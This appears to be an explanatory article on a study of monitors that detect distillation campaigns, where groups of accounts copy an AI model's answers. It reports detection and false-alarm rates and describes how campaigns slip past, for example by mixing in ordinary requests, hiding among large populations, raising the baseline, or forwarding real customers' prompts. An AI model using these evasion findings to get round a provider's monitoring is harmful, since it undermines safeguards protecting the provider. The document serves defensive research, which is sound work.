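If one account's vector is (1, 2) and another's is (3, 6), their cosine is 1 because both vectors point the same way. A third account with the vector (20, −10) is much more unusual, but its cosine with each of the others is 0. Someone with one intense hobby therefore doesn't prevent the monitor from detecting a group of accounts that all lean slightly towards the same subject. A group of 50 accounts contains 1,225 pairs, and slight agreement across most of them is hard to explain by chance.

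The monitor finds the group of accounts that agrees most and compares its score with those of similar groups in past weeks. In the 17 unseen weeks, three versions of the monitor caught 86%, 97% and 100% of simple campaigns, with false alarms in about 2% of tests. Monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of such campaigns in the development weeks.

A 2% false alarm rate is easier to accept here than in a filter that judges individual users. A provider that runs the test once a week should expect about one false alarm a year. But the estimate is rough, because all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks.

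The monitor was less reliable when a campaign also contained ordinary requests. Two of the three versions then caught nothing, and the most robust one caught 50% to 57%. An alarm also doesn't identify every account involved. In the development weeks, nearly all the accounts one version flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

### Ordinary users coordinate too

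Khilar's central idea is that a provider can detect a campaign only if it is more distinctive than the most coordinated group of ordinary users. Hundreds of students with the same homework deadline may ask about the same problems in the same week, and a company's software may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. Some group will always look more coordinated than the others, so the monitor needs a threshold that harmless groups rarely exceed.

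Suppose the most coordinated harmless group usually scores 2, but one week in 20 a large class works on the same assignment and scores 5. A provider that accepts false alarms in only 1% of weeks has to set the threshold above 5. A campaign that scores 4 will go unnoticed, even though it would be the highest-scoring group in 19 weeks out of 20.

A simple model assumes an average of ν independent harmless groups each week and a false alarm rate of α. To be detected, a campaign has to outrank all but a fraction α/ν of harmless groups. With 100 groups a week and a false alarm rate of 1%, it has to outrank all but one in 10,000. Khilar's data didn't fit this model well, because the threshold for one of the scores stayed roughly level as the number of accounts grew. Even so, the threshold depends on what harmless users do.

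A provider can measure its threshold before any campaign occurs, but it has to keep measuring. Khilar compared the strongest shared direction in real weeks with the strongest one after shuffling prompts between accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that ordinary users were no more coordinated than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, although both came from the same chat service. When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, they produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%.

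Updating the threshold regularly solves that problem, but a campaign already active during the weeks that the monitor treats as normal raises the threshold. In Khilar's tests, this sharply reduced detection in every version of the monitor. Khilar recommends keeping a fixed copy of older data alongside the recent data and checking how the threshold changes.

### Customers who look like a campaign

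Companies often test a model by sending it a standard set of exam questions. Khilar simulated this with groups of three or ten accounts working through a well-known maths test. These groups triggered one version of the monitor in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as actual distillation did. An exam covering many subjects triggered it in only 2% to 7% of those weeks.

The monitor detects groups of accounts asking about the same unusual subject. It can't distinguish a competitor copying the model from a customer testing it before deciding whether to buy. A service for software developers would probably have many more of these harmless tests than the consumer chat logs in the study, so its provider should expect more than one false alarm a year.

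Khilar also simulated a more active test, in which the provider slows down suspicious accounts at random times and checks whether other accounts take over their work. The test detected every campaign that moved its work to accounts the monitor hadn't flagged, but harmless teams that shared a workload also triggered it 82% to 98% of the time. It took 12 weeks and would disrupt legitimate customers.

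### When few of the accounts take part

In the main tests, 14% to 50% of the accounts the monitor examined belonged to the campaign. When that share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version of the monitor that was sensitive and also kept false alarms near 1%. The share could easily be this small at a large provider. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's three distillation cases combined would be 2.4% of a million accounts.

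Khilar mixed one campaign's 50 accounts into populations of up to 10,000. When a test was given the 50 accounts to examine, their combined score exceeded the threshold at every population size. But a monitor that had to find the group chose the wrong accounts more often as the population grew. The evidence is therefore still there in large populations, and part of the problem is finding the right accounts, which a better search method might improve.

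Dividing the accounts into smaller populations would raise the campaign's share only if the provider happened to keep the campaign's accounts together. Khilar ran 352 tests in which each small population contained just one of those accounts, and every detector failed in every test.

A provider could use payment and network data, such as shared payment cards, to identify a few of a campaign's accounts, then use the content of their prompts to find the rest. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found between 96% and 100% of the campaign's accounts by looking for others with similar interests. These tests used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign, so real results would probably be worse. Still, combining the two methods looks more promising than using either alone.

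### When the prompts come from real users

The hardest case to detect may be a service that forwards its customers' requests. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and saved at least some of the answers for training. That is only about six requests per account per day. Because real customers wrote the requests, their content might be no different from ordinary traffic.

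Khilar didn't simulate prompts coming from many accounts and considers this the most important experiment still to do. Forwarded requests might be detectable, for example if one account switches between several people's unrelated conversations. If they don't differ from ordinary traffic in any way, collecting more of them won't help the provider detect them.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that a stateful defence can't be effective using the requests alone when the provider can't tell which accounts are combining their answers. Their examples of what else it could need are reliable identity links, a cost for creating new identities, or control over how people use the answers.

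When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one by one. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, to make copied answers less useful for training.

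An identity check is milder than a ban because an innocent customer can pass it and keep the account, so a provider could use it on weaker evidence. But it takes away the customer's anonymity, and some people with good reasons for privacy may stop using the service instead.
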